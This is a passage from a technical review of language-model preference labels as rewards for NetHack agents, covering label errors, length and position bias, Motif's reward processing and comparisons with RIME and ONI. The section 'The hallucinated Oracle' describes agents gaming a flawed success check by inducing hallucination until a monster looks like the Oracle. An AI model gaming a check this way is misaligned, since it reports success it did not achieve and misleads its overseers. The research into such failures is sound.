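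Real errors are unlikely to be independent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the usual assumption that a language model has a single ranking and that random noise causes its inconsistencies. That assumption implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a should beat c at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two comparisons. The models' choices violated this by more than noise could explain, even with controls for the prompt, the order of the options and their labels. The choices were not about an agent's observations, so this is indirect evidence for captions.

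In the example of the door, the newt and the gold, the annotator used a different criterion for each pair, so one would expect several rankings at once. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) cites psychology research that traces many cycles in human preferences to the same source, combining several objectives into one verdict. Motif's default modifier encourages this because it lists monsters, gold and stairs as ways to raise the score but doesn't rank them. Asking the same question many times would only reproduce such a cycle more reliably.

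In a cycle, at least one of the three labels conflicts with any fixed ranking, but the cycle doesn't show which one. An annotator whose labels contain no cycles is consistent but may still be wrong. The table compares the three measurements for some extreme annotators, assuming that one caption in every pair is truly better and that the captions appear in random order.

| Annotator | Agreement with the true reward | Labels that change after a swap | Triples that form a cycle |
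|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first caption | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer caption | Depends on the captions | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the worse caption | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the comparison with a known reward can expose the last two, and it is the hardest of the three to carry out. A researcher can measure swaps and cycles on the actual captions because neither requires a known reward.

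### Whether larger models label better

Larger models usually encode more knowledge, which should help them label obscure messages. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to reach the third level of the dungeon, using the task reward plus an intrinsic reward based on labels from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Agents succeeded more often as the size of the annotator increased.

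Zheng and colleagues later ran Motif's published code with two newer models, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They trained agents with five random seeds on the score and oracle tasks and found no significant difference between the two models. They concluded that the smaller model was good enough for these tasks and used it for the rest of their work.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. A newer model with 8 billion parameters may encode as much knowledge of NetHack's common messages as an older one several times its size, and beyond a certain point extra knowledge may not change many labels. The tasks also differed, and five seeds could be too few to detect a moderate effect. Both comparisons measured how well an agent played after the labels had passed through a reward model, further processing and billions of steps of reinforcement learning, so neither measured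 the labels directly.

In other experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a simple reward that adds up word representations, without using a language model, came close to Motif on the same tasks. Since an agent can do that well without an annotator, performance on the score and oracle tasks is a weak test of whether one annotator is better than another. The simple method relied heavily on a rule that reduces the reward for a message each time it recurs within an episode. Without the rule, its success rate fell to zero on all three tasks they tried.

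An agent can also fail for reasons other than bad annotations. ONI's agents failed with the deduplicated list of captions, although the language model and the prompt were unchanged. Someone who judged the annotator by the agent's score would have blamed it for a fault in the sampling. Annotation mistakes can also go unnoticed if they concern messages that the agent rarely meets or messages whose reward the processing sets to zero.

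The published Llama 2 labels allow a more direct comparison. When two model sizes give opposite decisive labels for a pair, one of them must be wrong if either caption is better, and a NetHack player could review a sample of those pairs to decide which. Poor labels may have causes other than model size, though. In the grid world, even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 labelled poorly because it had no way to count.

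## What mistaken labels do to the learned reward and what limits the damage

Training has no way to check which labels are correct, so it fits the reward model to the mistaken ones along with the rest. The harm depends on how many mistakes there are and, even more, on whether they follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly shrink the differences between rewards, but if the mistakes consistently favour one kind of caption, the model learns to give observations with those captions more reward than they should get.

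### Random mistakes

Suppose an error-free annotator would prefer the first caption of a pair with probability p, and chance then reverses each decisive label with probability e, whatever the captions are. The first caption can win in two ways. Either the annotator prefers it and the label stays as it is, with probability (1 − e)p, or the annotator prefers the other caption and the label flips, with probability e(1 − p). The observed preference q is the sum of the two:

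q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The reward model fits its gap to q instead of p, so the gap becomes ln(q / (1 − q)). The table shows the result for three true preferences.

| True preference p | Gap without errors | Gap with 10% flips | Gap with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The better caption keeps the higher reward in every row. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so q stays on the same side of ½ as p whenever e is below ½. At e = ½ the labels carry no information, and when e is above ½ the order reverses.

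Mistaken labels distort the sizes of the gaps between captions' rewards more than the order of those rewards. If a share e of the labels is flipped, even a caption that should always win loses that share of its comparisons, so the gap between two captions cannot exceed ln((1 − e)/e). This limit is 2.20 when 10 per cent of labels are flipped and 0.85 at 30 per cent, so at the higher rate a huge achievement earns hardly more than a moderate one.

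In a full dataset, each caption is compared with many others, and flipped labels no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Flips still leave the learned ranking unchanged if the method draws its pairs at random, as Motif does, and the network can give each caption its own value. At the best fit, a caption's predicted share of wins equals its share of wins in the labels, counting a refusal as half a win. Flipping labels with probability e < 1/2 changes that share from s to e + (1 − 2e)s, which moves all the shares closer to one half without changing their order.

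This holds only with enough labels. Flips multiply the difference between q and one half by 1 − 2e, so ranking two close captions equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The multiple is 1.6 at 10 per cent flips, 2.8 at 20 per cent, 6.25 at 30 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. By this estimate, half a million labels with 20 per cent flipped are about as informative as 180,000 unflipped ones. Motif needed only around 100,000, so adding random errors at that rate would probably do it little harm.

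### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose "You kill the newt!" should have a reward 0.5 higher than "You see here a runed dagger.", but the annotator has a length bias that adds 1.0 to the longer caption's score. The dagger caption then scores 0.5 higher, and the annotator chooses the newt caption in 38 per cent of comparisons instead of 62 per cent. The bias reverses the preference in every pair where the shorter caption is better by less than 1.0.

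Collecting more pairs only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. If each label were an independent draw, the newt would win a majority of 25 comparisons about one time in ten, but almost never a majority of a thousand.

The usual check on the reward model, its loss on held-out labels, wouldn't reveal the length bias either. Klissarov and colleagues hold out 20 per cent of Motif's labels and train for ten epochs, by which time the held-out loss has stabilised. The held-out labels come from the same annotator and have the same length bias, so a network that has learned to reward length predicts them better than one that hasn't. Random flips do raise the held-out loss, because no reward model can predict which labels were flipped.

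A preference for one position in the prompt is also systematic, but it does less damage in Motif, where each caption is equally likely to come first. Suppose one caption deserves a reward 1.0 higher, and the annotator's bias towards the second position also adds 1.0. The annotator picks the better caption 88 per cent of the time when it comes second and 50 per cent when it comes first. The average is 69 per cent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.80 instead of 1.0. Like random flips, position bias shrinks the gap but can't reverse it. A length bias favours the same caption in either order, so swapping the order doesn't offset it.

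### Asking the same question again

Querying the annotator several times about a pair and taking the majority answer helps catch mistakes only if the answers vary and the correct one is the most common. Motif samples at a low temperature, so the answers should hardly vary, and a repeated query would usually repeat the mistake.

Taking a majority vote over several answers at a higher temperature wouldn't necessarily help. If the model chose the wrong caption in 60 per cent of independent answers, the majority of five would be wrong 68 per cent of the time. If it chose the right caption in 60 per cent, the majority would be right 68 per cent of the time, but a single answer at a low temperature would nearly always be right. A vote might still correct a mistake that came from one unlikely misreading, because the model writes an analysis before its label and a higher temperature would also vary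 the analysis.

Near-identical answers also mean the dataset contains less evidence than its size suggests. If a blank caption is paired with the same common message 200 times, the 200 labels amount to little more than one judgement, but the reward model fits a large reward gap between the two, as though the annotator were certain.

Mistakes can still cancel across different pairs. The value of "You kill the newt!" depends on its comparisons with many other captions, so one wrong label has a limited effect. But if the annotator misreads a caption the same way every time, the mistake affects every comparison involving that caption. This may explain the low rank of "Everything looks SO boring now."

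### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Lee and colleagues' 2021 benchmark of simulated annotators included two that gave wrong labels. The "Mistake" annotator reversed the correct label 10 per cent of the time. The "Stoc" annotator chose at random, using Bradley–Terry probabilities calculated from the true rewards, so it erred mostly on pairs with similar rewards. In the tasks, two kinds of simulated robot had to walk, and a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object to a target. The annotators compared 50-step clips of the walking robots and 25-step clips of the arm.

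Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, each over ten runs. PrefPPO updates the approach of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE first explores without a task, then recalculates the rewards of all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. For walking, they compared the true reward each agent earned with that of an agent trained on the true reward, and for the arm, they measured the success rate. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often performed poorly with either of the annotators that made mistakes.

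The "Stoc" annotator's mistakes follow exactly the pattern that the reward model assumes, so with unlimited labels they would not bias the reward. The poor performance therefore probably came from having too few labels to average the errors out. The budgets were at most 2,000 labels for the walking tasks and 20,000 for the arm.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how PEBBLE's performance falls as the flip rate rises. The table gives averages over at least five runs. The return is the total true reward in an episode.

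| Task | Measure | Correct labels | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Return | 877 | 749 | 431 |
| Button press | Success rate | 100% | 93% | 22% |

The agents trained with 30 per cent of labels flipped did badly even though they had twice as many labels (1,000 for Walker and 20,000 for the button task) as those trained with 10 per cent flipped. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, the return fell from 620 with correct labels to 125 with 30 per cent flipped.

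These losses look much worse than the calculation for random flips would suggest, but PEBBLE has far fewer labels than Motif. For Walker, 1,000 labels with 30 per cent flips are worth only about 160 correct ones. A flexible network can also memorise wrong labels for particular clips, whereas Motif's reward model has to give a recurring caption the same value every time. PEBBLE also gathers new clips with an agent already trained on the faulty reward, so early errors affect later data, while Motif's pairs come from a fixed dataset.

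Cheng and colleagues' tests of their own method, RIME, support the idea that more labels counteract random flips. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, doubling the number of labels raised the return on Walker from 493 to 741 and the success rate on the button task from 39 to 80 per cent. At 20 per cent, where the flips had done less damage, doubling the labels helped less, raising the return on Walker from 806 to 894 and the success rate on the button task from 92 to 93 per cent.

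A systematic error did little harm in some of Lee and colleagues' tests. Their "Myopic" annotator gives more weight to the end of a clip, with about two thirds of the weight on the last 10 of 50 steps. PEBBLE's return on Walker was 763 with this annotator and 877 with the correct one, while its results on Quadruped and the button task hardly changed. A robot that is walking well at the end of a short clip was probably walking well earlier too, so the bias seldom changes which clip the annotator prefers. A bias toward longer captions would also do little harm if longer captions usually described better events.

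Cheng and colleagues also had five students without a background in robotics train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 labels per agent. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. Even so, agents trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and did much better than those trained with PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random flips, 100 labels would have been worth about four correct ones, which seems far too few to learn a backflip from. The students probably disagreed with the experts' function mainly on close pairs, or had reasonable preferences that it didn't capture. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can learn from a set of labels.

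Errors in the reward can also accumulate during agent training. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward differs from the true one by at most δ on average over what an agent encounters, the agent's estimate of long-term reward is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average, where γ is the discount factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.05 per step could add up to an error of 5 in the long-term estimate. This worst case requires all the errors to have the same sign, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

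### How Motif processes the reward

Motif doesn't correct individual labels. Instead, it changes the reward model's output in three steps before the agent receives it.

The method first subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. This puts the rewards on a standard scale, so the weights given to the intrinsic and task rewards have a predictable effect, but it can't restore differences that flipped labels have compressed unevenly. If flipped labels were so frequent that most of the remaining differences were noise, this step would enlarge the noise too.

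Next, Motif sets every reward below the median to zero. Klissarov and colleagues say they do this to reduce the noise from an imperfect annotator. Mistakes about the order of two captions in the lower half then have no effect on the agent, because both captions get zero reward, but mistakes in the upper half can still affect it.

The threshold is the median, but zero on the normalised scale is the mean, and the two can differ. If the median is below the mean, captions that score between the two pass the threshold with small negative rewards. If the median is above the mean, the threshold also removes some small positive rewards. ONI has no fixed dataset for computing a median, so Zheng and colleagues use a quantile of the standard normal distribution instead.

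Finally, Motif divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the caption has appeared in the current episode. Klissarov and colleagues describe this number as a count of previous appearances, but it presumably includes the current one, since otherwise the first reward would be divided by zero. The second appearance earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh.

The table follows four captions through the steps, using invented normalised values and a median of 0.1.

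| Caption | Normalised value | 1st appearance | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You kill the newt!" | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| "It's a wall." | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| "You kick the kitten." | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Everything looks SO boring now." | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division matters most for mistakes that the agent can exploit at will, such as the high reward for "It's a wall." If the agent could produce that caption 10,000 times in an episode, it would collect 11,000 in reward without the division. With it, the agent can't collect more than 1.33, however many times the caption appears, because the sum of 1/n³ never exceeds about 1.202.

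The limit applies to each exact text. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" have separate counts, which is useful because it rewards the agent for varied achievements. But it also weakens the protection against length bias, because each new combination of events in one message is a new text with a count of 1. An agent could keep earning inflated rewards for long messages as long as their wording varied.

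Klissarov and colleagues varied the count exponent and the threshold on the task of maximising the game score. Performance was similar over a wide range of values for both, except that the agent got stuck in endless loops when the exponent was 0, which removes the division. The annotator had favoured captions about armour and weapons, which a good player would want, but the task's set of actions doesn't allow the agent to use them. The division therefore also prevents failures caused by reasonable preferences that the agent can't act on.

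The case for the threshold is weaker. If performance barely depends on where the threshold lies, noise in the lower rewards may not have been a serious problem, or the division by counts may already have dealt with it. The test also covered only the score task, where the game's own fairly frequent rewards could compensate for some mistakes.

Klissarov and colleagues also varied the weight of the task reward. Agents scored highest when it was about 0.1, the same as the weight of the intrinsic reward. As the weight increased further, performance tended to fall, eventually to the level of an agent trained on the score alone. Since the game's own reward contains no annotation errors, this suggests that the labels' guidance helped more than their mistakes hurt on this task.

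Another test replaced the learned reward with a value of 1 for every message, which removes all the information in the labels. None of the baselines in that set of comparisons was competitive with Motif. The processing limits the damage from bad labels, but the method still needs good ones.

The reward model correctly ranks kicking the kitten near the bottom, but after the threshold that event earns 0, the same as any other caption in the lower half. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold reduces noise but loses some of the reward's meaning. The agent can still learn to avoid a bad event if the event reduces its later rewards, as starvation does. The threshold also makes some mistakes less harmful. The reward model values the message about the end of a hallucination too low, but because of the threshold the agent only misses a reward for recovering and receives no penalty.

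### Changing the loss

If researchers know the error rate e, they can build it into the loss. The reward model then predicts the label with probability e + (1 − 2e)p instead of p. In the earlier example, a true preference of 0.95 and a flip rate of 10 per cent produced labels that favoured the better caption 86 per cent of the time. The adjusted loss on these labels is lowest at p = 0.95, which recovers the original gap of 2.94. It also limits the penalty for any one label to −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, so a single flip can't dominate.

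The result depends on how accurate the assumed error rate is. Suppose the annotator makes no random errors and prefers one caption 95 per cent of the time, but the loss assumes that 10 per cent of labels are flipped. The adjusted prediction can't exceed 0.90, so training keeps widening the fitted gap without the prediction ever reaching 0.95. A language model should also make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on obscure ones, so a single rate is unrealistic. No fixed rate can correct a length bias, because the formula treats both captions alike.

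Label smoothing is a simpler way to allow for errors. It replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues tried these values on Walker with 500 labels from the "Mistake" annotator and found only marginal gains. Cheng and colleagues found that smoothing almost completely failed when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped.

This may be because random flips have already made the reward model less confident, and smoothing makes it less confident still. If 86 per cent of the labels favour a caption, the reward gap without smoothing is 1.82, which is too small. Smoothing lowers the average target to 0.82 and the gap to 1.54.

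Cheng and colleagues compared smoothing with other methods with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. One replaces the logarithmic penalty with the absolute difference between the label and the prediction, which gives surprising labels less influence. Another drops the labels with the largest penalties, up to 30 per cent of the total.

| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
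|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE unchanged | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With absolute difference | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Without the most surprising labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The results varied widely between runs. For example, RIME's success rate on the hammer task had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. But the two methods that remove suspect labels had the highest averages on all four tasks.

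### Filtering suspect pairs

RIME uses the reward model's predictions to find suspect labels. It relies on an observation from other areas of machine learning that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, a label with a high loss is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

Suppose the penalty for a correct label never exceeds 0.2. The reward model then gives every correct label a probability of at least e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. A reversed label gets at most the remaining 0.18, so its penalty is at least −ln 0.18, or about 1.7. A threshold between 0.2 and 1.7 would separate the correct labels from the reversed ones.

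In practice, the penalties for correct and mistaken labels overlap, so RIME recalculates its threshold at each update from the largest penalty among the labels it used in the previous one. It adds a margin to avoid discarding correct labels for unfamiliar behaviour, and narrows that margin during training. RIME trains on labels below the threshold and ignores those above it, unless the penalty exceeds about 6.9. A penalty that high means the reward model gave the label a probability below one in a thousand, so RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

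The filter can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. On the button task, the threshold settled at 0.71, so by the end RIME ignored any label to which the reward model gave a probability below about 0.49. That included nearly every label that contradicted the model's prediction. If the model has learned a length bias, the labels that contradict its predictions may be correct, and filtering them out would strengthen the bias.

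RIME therefore depends on how it trains the reward model before collecting any preferences. In this stage, the model learns to predict how unusual each state is. Without it, the return on Walker with 30 per cent of labels flipped fell from 741 to 457, and success on the button task fell from 80 to 65 per cent. For captions, it might be safer to use the filter to collect suspect pairs and have a person or a stronger model check them.

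### Asking in both orders or asking several models

A method can cancel a position bias by querying each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does this when training agents to write messages without disclosing private details inappropriately. A language model compares two of an agent's responses on a scale from −2 to +2, once in each order. If the first position always adds b to a response's advantage s, the two scores are s + b and s − b, and their average is s unless one of the scores reaches the end of the scale.

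Motif collects labels rather than scores, but it could query each pair in both orders, keep the label if the answers agree, and record ∅ if they conflict. Suppose position alone decides 20 per cent of pairs, and in the rest the annotator prefers the better caption 95 per cent of the time. With one random order per pair, the better caption wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86 per cent of the time. With both orders, each conflicting pair counts as half a win, so the total is still 86 per cent. The fitted gap is therefore 1.82 in both cases. The second query removes some randomness but doesn't restore the true gap.

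Motif could use the same number of queries to label twice as many pairs once each, which would probably be more useful than labeling each pair twice and averaging the results. Averaging makes more sense in Tamber and colleagues' system because each response's reward comes directly from a few comparisons, so errors have little chance to cancel. Averaging can't correct a length bias in either system.

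Voting across different models can correct mistakes that the models don't share. If three annotators each err on 20 per cent of pairs independently, the majority is wrong on about 10 per cent. If instead all three make the same mistake on 10 per cent of pairs and err independently on the rest, with each still wrong on 20 per cent overall, the majority is wrong on about 13 per cent. Adding more annotators with the same shared mistakes could not bring the rate below 10 per cent.

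Tamber and colleagues use three large open models in this way to choose which pairs of responses to show to people, keeping a pair only if a majority of the models agree on the better response. They also found that all three models produced too many medical scenarios when generating test cases. This bias appeared in writing rather than judging, but it is a reason not to assume that models from different developers make independent mistakes.

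Correcting a shared mistake takes information from outside the models. Tamber and colleagues collected human judgements, with written explanations, of two reference responses to each prompt. They report that the language model judged new responses more reliably when its own prompt included these. The human judgements were imperfect too, since pairs of annotators agreed on the better response only 78 per cent of the time. In NetHack, an experienced player could explain in a similar note that the message "Everything looks SO boring now." usually means the hero has recovered.

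## What agents trained on the labels do, and how other ways of asking compare

Mistaken labels matter only through their effect on an agent's behavior, so the main tests of Motif measure how well its agents play. Klissarov and colleagues used five tasks from the NetHack Learning Environment. In the score task, the agent earns the game's own points. In three staircase tasks, it earns a reward of 50 for entering the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, and in the oracle task, it earns the same reward for standing next to the Oracle.

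For each task, they trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone, the task reward alone, and both together, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They also trained agents on the task reward plus a novelty bonus from a standard method called Random Network Distillation (RND). In RND, one network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the size of the error can serve as a reward for finding them, whether or not they are useful.

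### Results on NetHack

On the score task, the agent trained only on the intrinsic reward finished with a higher score than the agent trained on the score itself. Adding the RND bonus to the score made little difference. The agent trained on both the intrinsic reward and the score did best and needed less training.

The score-trained agent is outscored because of how it plays. It hurries down the dungeon, where each new level brings points and more gold, and meets monsters it is too weak to fight. The agent with only the intrinsic reward kills more monsters, gains more experience levels and lives longer, which gives it more time to pick up points. The agent with both rewards doesn't live as long as the intrinsic-only agent, but it goes down with better fighting skills and collects more gold and a higher score. So the score was a reasonable goal but hard to learn from, because going for the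 quickest points led to an early death.

However, the intrinsic reward was not entirely independent of the score, because the default prompt names the score and the captions came from agents trained on it. The result still shows that an agent can do well without receiving any points during its own training.

Results on the sparse tasks were more mixed. Motif learned to reach the second level faster than the baselines, but RND had a higher success rate by the end of training. On the third- and fourth-level tasks, agents trained with the task reward alone or with RND never succeeded. Motif made significant progress on these tasks with the intrinsic reward alone, and more when the task reward was added. On the oracle task, Motif with both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of games. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had made meaningful progress on that task without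 human demonstrations.

They tried two more novelty bonuses, E3B and NovelD, with weights from 0.0001 to 10. Neither was competitive with Motif, so it is less likely that Motif won because its rivals' weights were badly chosen. They also had a language model choose the actions directly, but it made no progress, though they concede that much more work on the prompt might have helped.

### Whether the agent spares its pet

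A NetHack hero starts the game with a pet. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could kill for points itself. Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4 ± 0.63 per cent of the time, while the agent trained on the intrinsic reward did so 33.4 ± 25.14 per cent of the time.

They take this as evidence that the intrinsic reward captures a human intuition, since most players would not kill a pet needlessly. The difference between the averages is large, but so is the second spread. If that spread is a standard deviation across training runs, as in the main results, agents trained on the same labels can differ widely, from killing the pet in 8 per cent of games at one standard deviation below the average to 59 per cent at one above it.

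The agent may also kill fewer pets on average mainly because it no longer earns points for killing them, rather than because its reward places value on the pet. Motif's threshold turns the low reward for kicking a kitten into zero, so the agent receives no direct penalty for it. The reward model also doesn't consistently favor treating pets well, since one of its lowest-ranked messages is the harmless "You swap places with your kitten."

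### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues found that Motif's agents were solving the oracle task while almost never going past the first level, even though the real Oracle is several levels further down.

The agents had found a flaw in how the environment detects success. It checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent on the screen, even when the agent is hallucinating. In NetHack, hallucination makes monsters appear as other, randomly chosen characters, so the agent gets the reward of 50 if a monster beside it happens to look like the Oracle.

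To exploit this, the agent has to survive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse. It then finds another monster and stands next to it instead of fighting it as it normally would. The monster looks like a yeti, then like something else, and eventually like the Oracle.

NetHack has nearly 400 kinds of monster. If all are equally likely to appear, even a 30 per cent chance of seeing the Oracle requires about 140 changes of the hallucinated appearance, and few heroes would survive 140 turns beside a hostile monster. But pressing Enter changes the appearance without using a turn, so the agent can keep pressing it until the Oracle appears.

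Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that rewards which each lead to aligned behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour when combined. They attribute it to the intrinsic reward giving the agent new abilities, which it could then use to exploit the task reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, also speculates that the intrinsic reward made the agent's search more powerful and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game.

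A more specific reason is probably that the intrinsic reward encouraged the first steps of the trick, killing monsters and eating their corpses, long before the agent first hallucinated an Oracle. Several messages about killing monsters are near the top of the list of preferred messages, as are two that offer the hero a corpse to eat.

After the first few successes, the task reward would have influenced the agent's behavior far more than the intrinsic reward. In this task, the task reward had a weight of 10 and the intrinsic reward had a weight of 0.1. One success therefore adds 10 × 50 = 500 to the agent's total, while a message with a processed value of 1.6 adds only 0.16.

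The exploit doesn't depend on mistaken labels. An annotator that judged every pair correctly would still prefer killing a monster to bumping into a wall, and the agent would still become good enough to find the flaw. A better annotator could make the exploit more reliable. On the oracle task, agents succeeded much more consistently with labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with labels from the two smaller versions, and if they used the same exploit, the larger model's labels made them better at hallucinating.

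One could object to calling the task reward aligned by itself, because agents trained on it alone failed to do anything useful rather than behaving well. The flaw was already in the reward, and any other method that made an agent equally capable might have exposed it. The term still describes a real problem for testing, because someone who tried each reward separately would have seen nothing wrong.

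Klissarov and colleagues then corrected the task so that success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. With both rewards, Motif still found the real Oracle in some games, but less often than it had met the original success condition. With the intrinsic reward alone, it did only slightly better than the baselines. The researchers suggest that naming the task in the prompt could help, since the Oracle appears in only one of the dungeon's two branches.

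Rewording the prompt also changed what the agent did, even on the uncorrected task. The reworded prompt, described earlier, contains nothing about hallucination or the Oracle, but the agent trained on the resulting labels went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle, as intended. Klissarov and colleagues' explanation is that the wording changes some preferences, which changes the reward and therefore what the agent learns.

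There is no sign that the reworded prompt produced more accurate labels. A researcher comparing the two prompts by their results on the score task would have considered them interchangeable. The 30 per cent success rate also looked good, and only watching the games showed that it was misleading. Checking the labels, or even the reward function, is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do when a second reward is added.

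### Yes-or-no questions instead of comparisons

In ONI, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the annotator needs to compare captions. In two of ONI's three versions, the annotator receives one caption at a time and labels it helpful or unhelpful. The lookup version stores these labels in a table and gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the agent meets a caption listed as helpful. The classifier version trains a network to predict the label and gives a reward of 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" is above one half. In the ranking version, the annotator compares pairs of captions, as in Motif.

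The experiments used five seeds on the score, oracle, third-level and fourth-level tasks. Agents trained with the classifier matched those trained with Motif on every task except oracle, where they still did well. The lookup table did slightly but consistently worse than the classifier. Ranking did not significantly improve on the classifier.

They also trained agents without any task reward and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of different places visited. The classifier beat Motif on three of the four.

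Ranking did not do better than yes-or-no labels, even though it can express degrees. With yes-or-no labels, an agent gets the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds, or a rare artefact. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this hardly matters in their tasks, because they take place at the start of the game, where an agent meets only a small fraction of NetHack's messages. They expect ranking to be more useful in settings with more varied observations.

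That explanation is plausible, but the versions of ONI differ in more than the form of the question. Only the prompt for single captions has worked examples, and it reserves the positive label for "extremely helpful" messages. The ranking version also collects fewer annotations, and its reward model takes the game state as an extra input. The experiment shows that yes-or-no labels are good enough for early NetHack, but it is weaker evidence that comparisons have no advantage.

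Zheng and colleagues knew about the hallucination trick but kept the original oracle task because it is still a hard problem with a sparse reward. A high success rate on it therefore means that an agent satisfied the environment's check, whether or not it used the trick.

The simple reward that adds up word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) came close to ONI on these tasks but, as described earlier, could not tell opposite goals apart. Zheng and colleagues also tried a network that encodes whole sentences, which might have preserved more of the meaning but slowed training from 28,000 game steps per second to 1,400.

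The version of ONI that did distinguish the goals also used yes-or-no labels. It was the lookup version according to the main text and the classifier according to a figure caption, but neither version compares pairs. So in NetHack, a language model seems to be needed mainly to follow the stated goal, and it can do that without comparing pairs.

### Preferences compared with ratings, code and similarity

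Pairwise comparisons look better when the test covers more than NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents in NetHack, Wordle, MetaWorld and a set of five difficult web tasks called MiniWob-Hard. In the MetaWorld tasks, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a football into a goal or sweeps a cube into a hole. The agents' only reward was derived from a language model, with Llama 3 used for the text environments and PaliGemma for the images from MetaWorld.

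They compared four ways of obtaining the reward, each with ten seeds:

- preferences between two observations, turned into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model
- a rating of each observation from 0 to 5
- a program, written by the language model, that calculates the reward
- the similarity between embeddings of the observation and of the goal

Only preferences gave useful rewards in all four environments. Ratings did almost as well on the short web tasks but fell much further behind on harder, open-ended ones such as NetHack. Similarity did worst overall. Programs worked well only where the environment supplied suitable variables.

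The gap between preferences and ratings probably exists because ratings have to be consistent across thousands of separate queries. If a language model gives 3 to opening a door in one query, it should give more than 3 to something better in another, even though it has no record of the first answer. If it doesn't use fractions, it also has only six ratings to choose from, so many different events would get the same one. In a comparison, the language model gets both events in the same query, and the reward model learns the scale afterwards.

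The case against programs is less clear, because it depends on how much help the language model gets. Klissarov and colleagues examined this in MetaWorld. The table gives the agents' performance and standard error. "Measurements" are the positions and other numbers that the simulator provides.

| Source of the reward | Input | Extra help | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program by GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% ± 1% |
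| Program by GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstration | 79% ± 7% |
| Program by Llama 3 70B | Measurements | None | 0% ± 1% |
| Program by Llama 3 70B | Measurements | Background knowledge | 10% ± 3% |
| Program by GPT-4o | Measurements | None | 5% ± 3% |
| Program by GPT-4o | Measurements | Background knowledge | 76% ± 6% |
| Preferences by PaliGemma | Images | None | 72% ± 8% |

The best programs did about as well as preferences, given the size of the errors. But they needed a much stronger model and either a demonstration or an explanation of the environment, whereas the preferences came from a small open model. Preferences are therefore easier to obtain, but not necessarily better when someone can supply the extra help.

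Although the average was 72 per cent, PaliGemma's preferences led to only 15 per cent success on the task of sweeping the cube. If that average covers the three tasks before any further training, success on the other two must have been at or very near 100 per cent.

"Preference" may also be an imprecise word for what PaliGemma provided. The prompts for the text environments have the model choose which of two descriptions shows more progress. The published MetaWorld prompt instead has it judge whether the first image satisfies the task, and then whether the second does. Each pair still gets one label, but the label seems to come from two separate judgements rather than a direct comparison.

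Klissarov and colleagues also compared the preference-based rewards with rewards designed by people. The average results were 89.9 for the preference-based rewards and 86.3 for the human-designed ones. They don't claim that language models write better rewards than experts, and the MetaWorld figure comes from a version of PaliGemma with additional training. But the comparison does suggest that little performance is lost by using preferences instead of ordinary hand-written rewards.

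### Putting exploration into the prompt

Motif's counting rule, which shrinks the reward for repeated messages, is easy to apply to short game text but hard to apply to images or sensor readings, which rarely repeat exactly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore tried to get the same effect in NetHack by changing the question they asked the language model.

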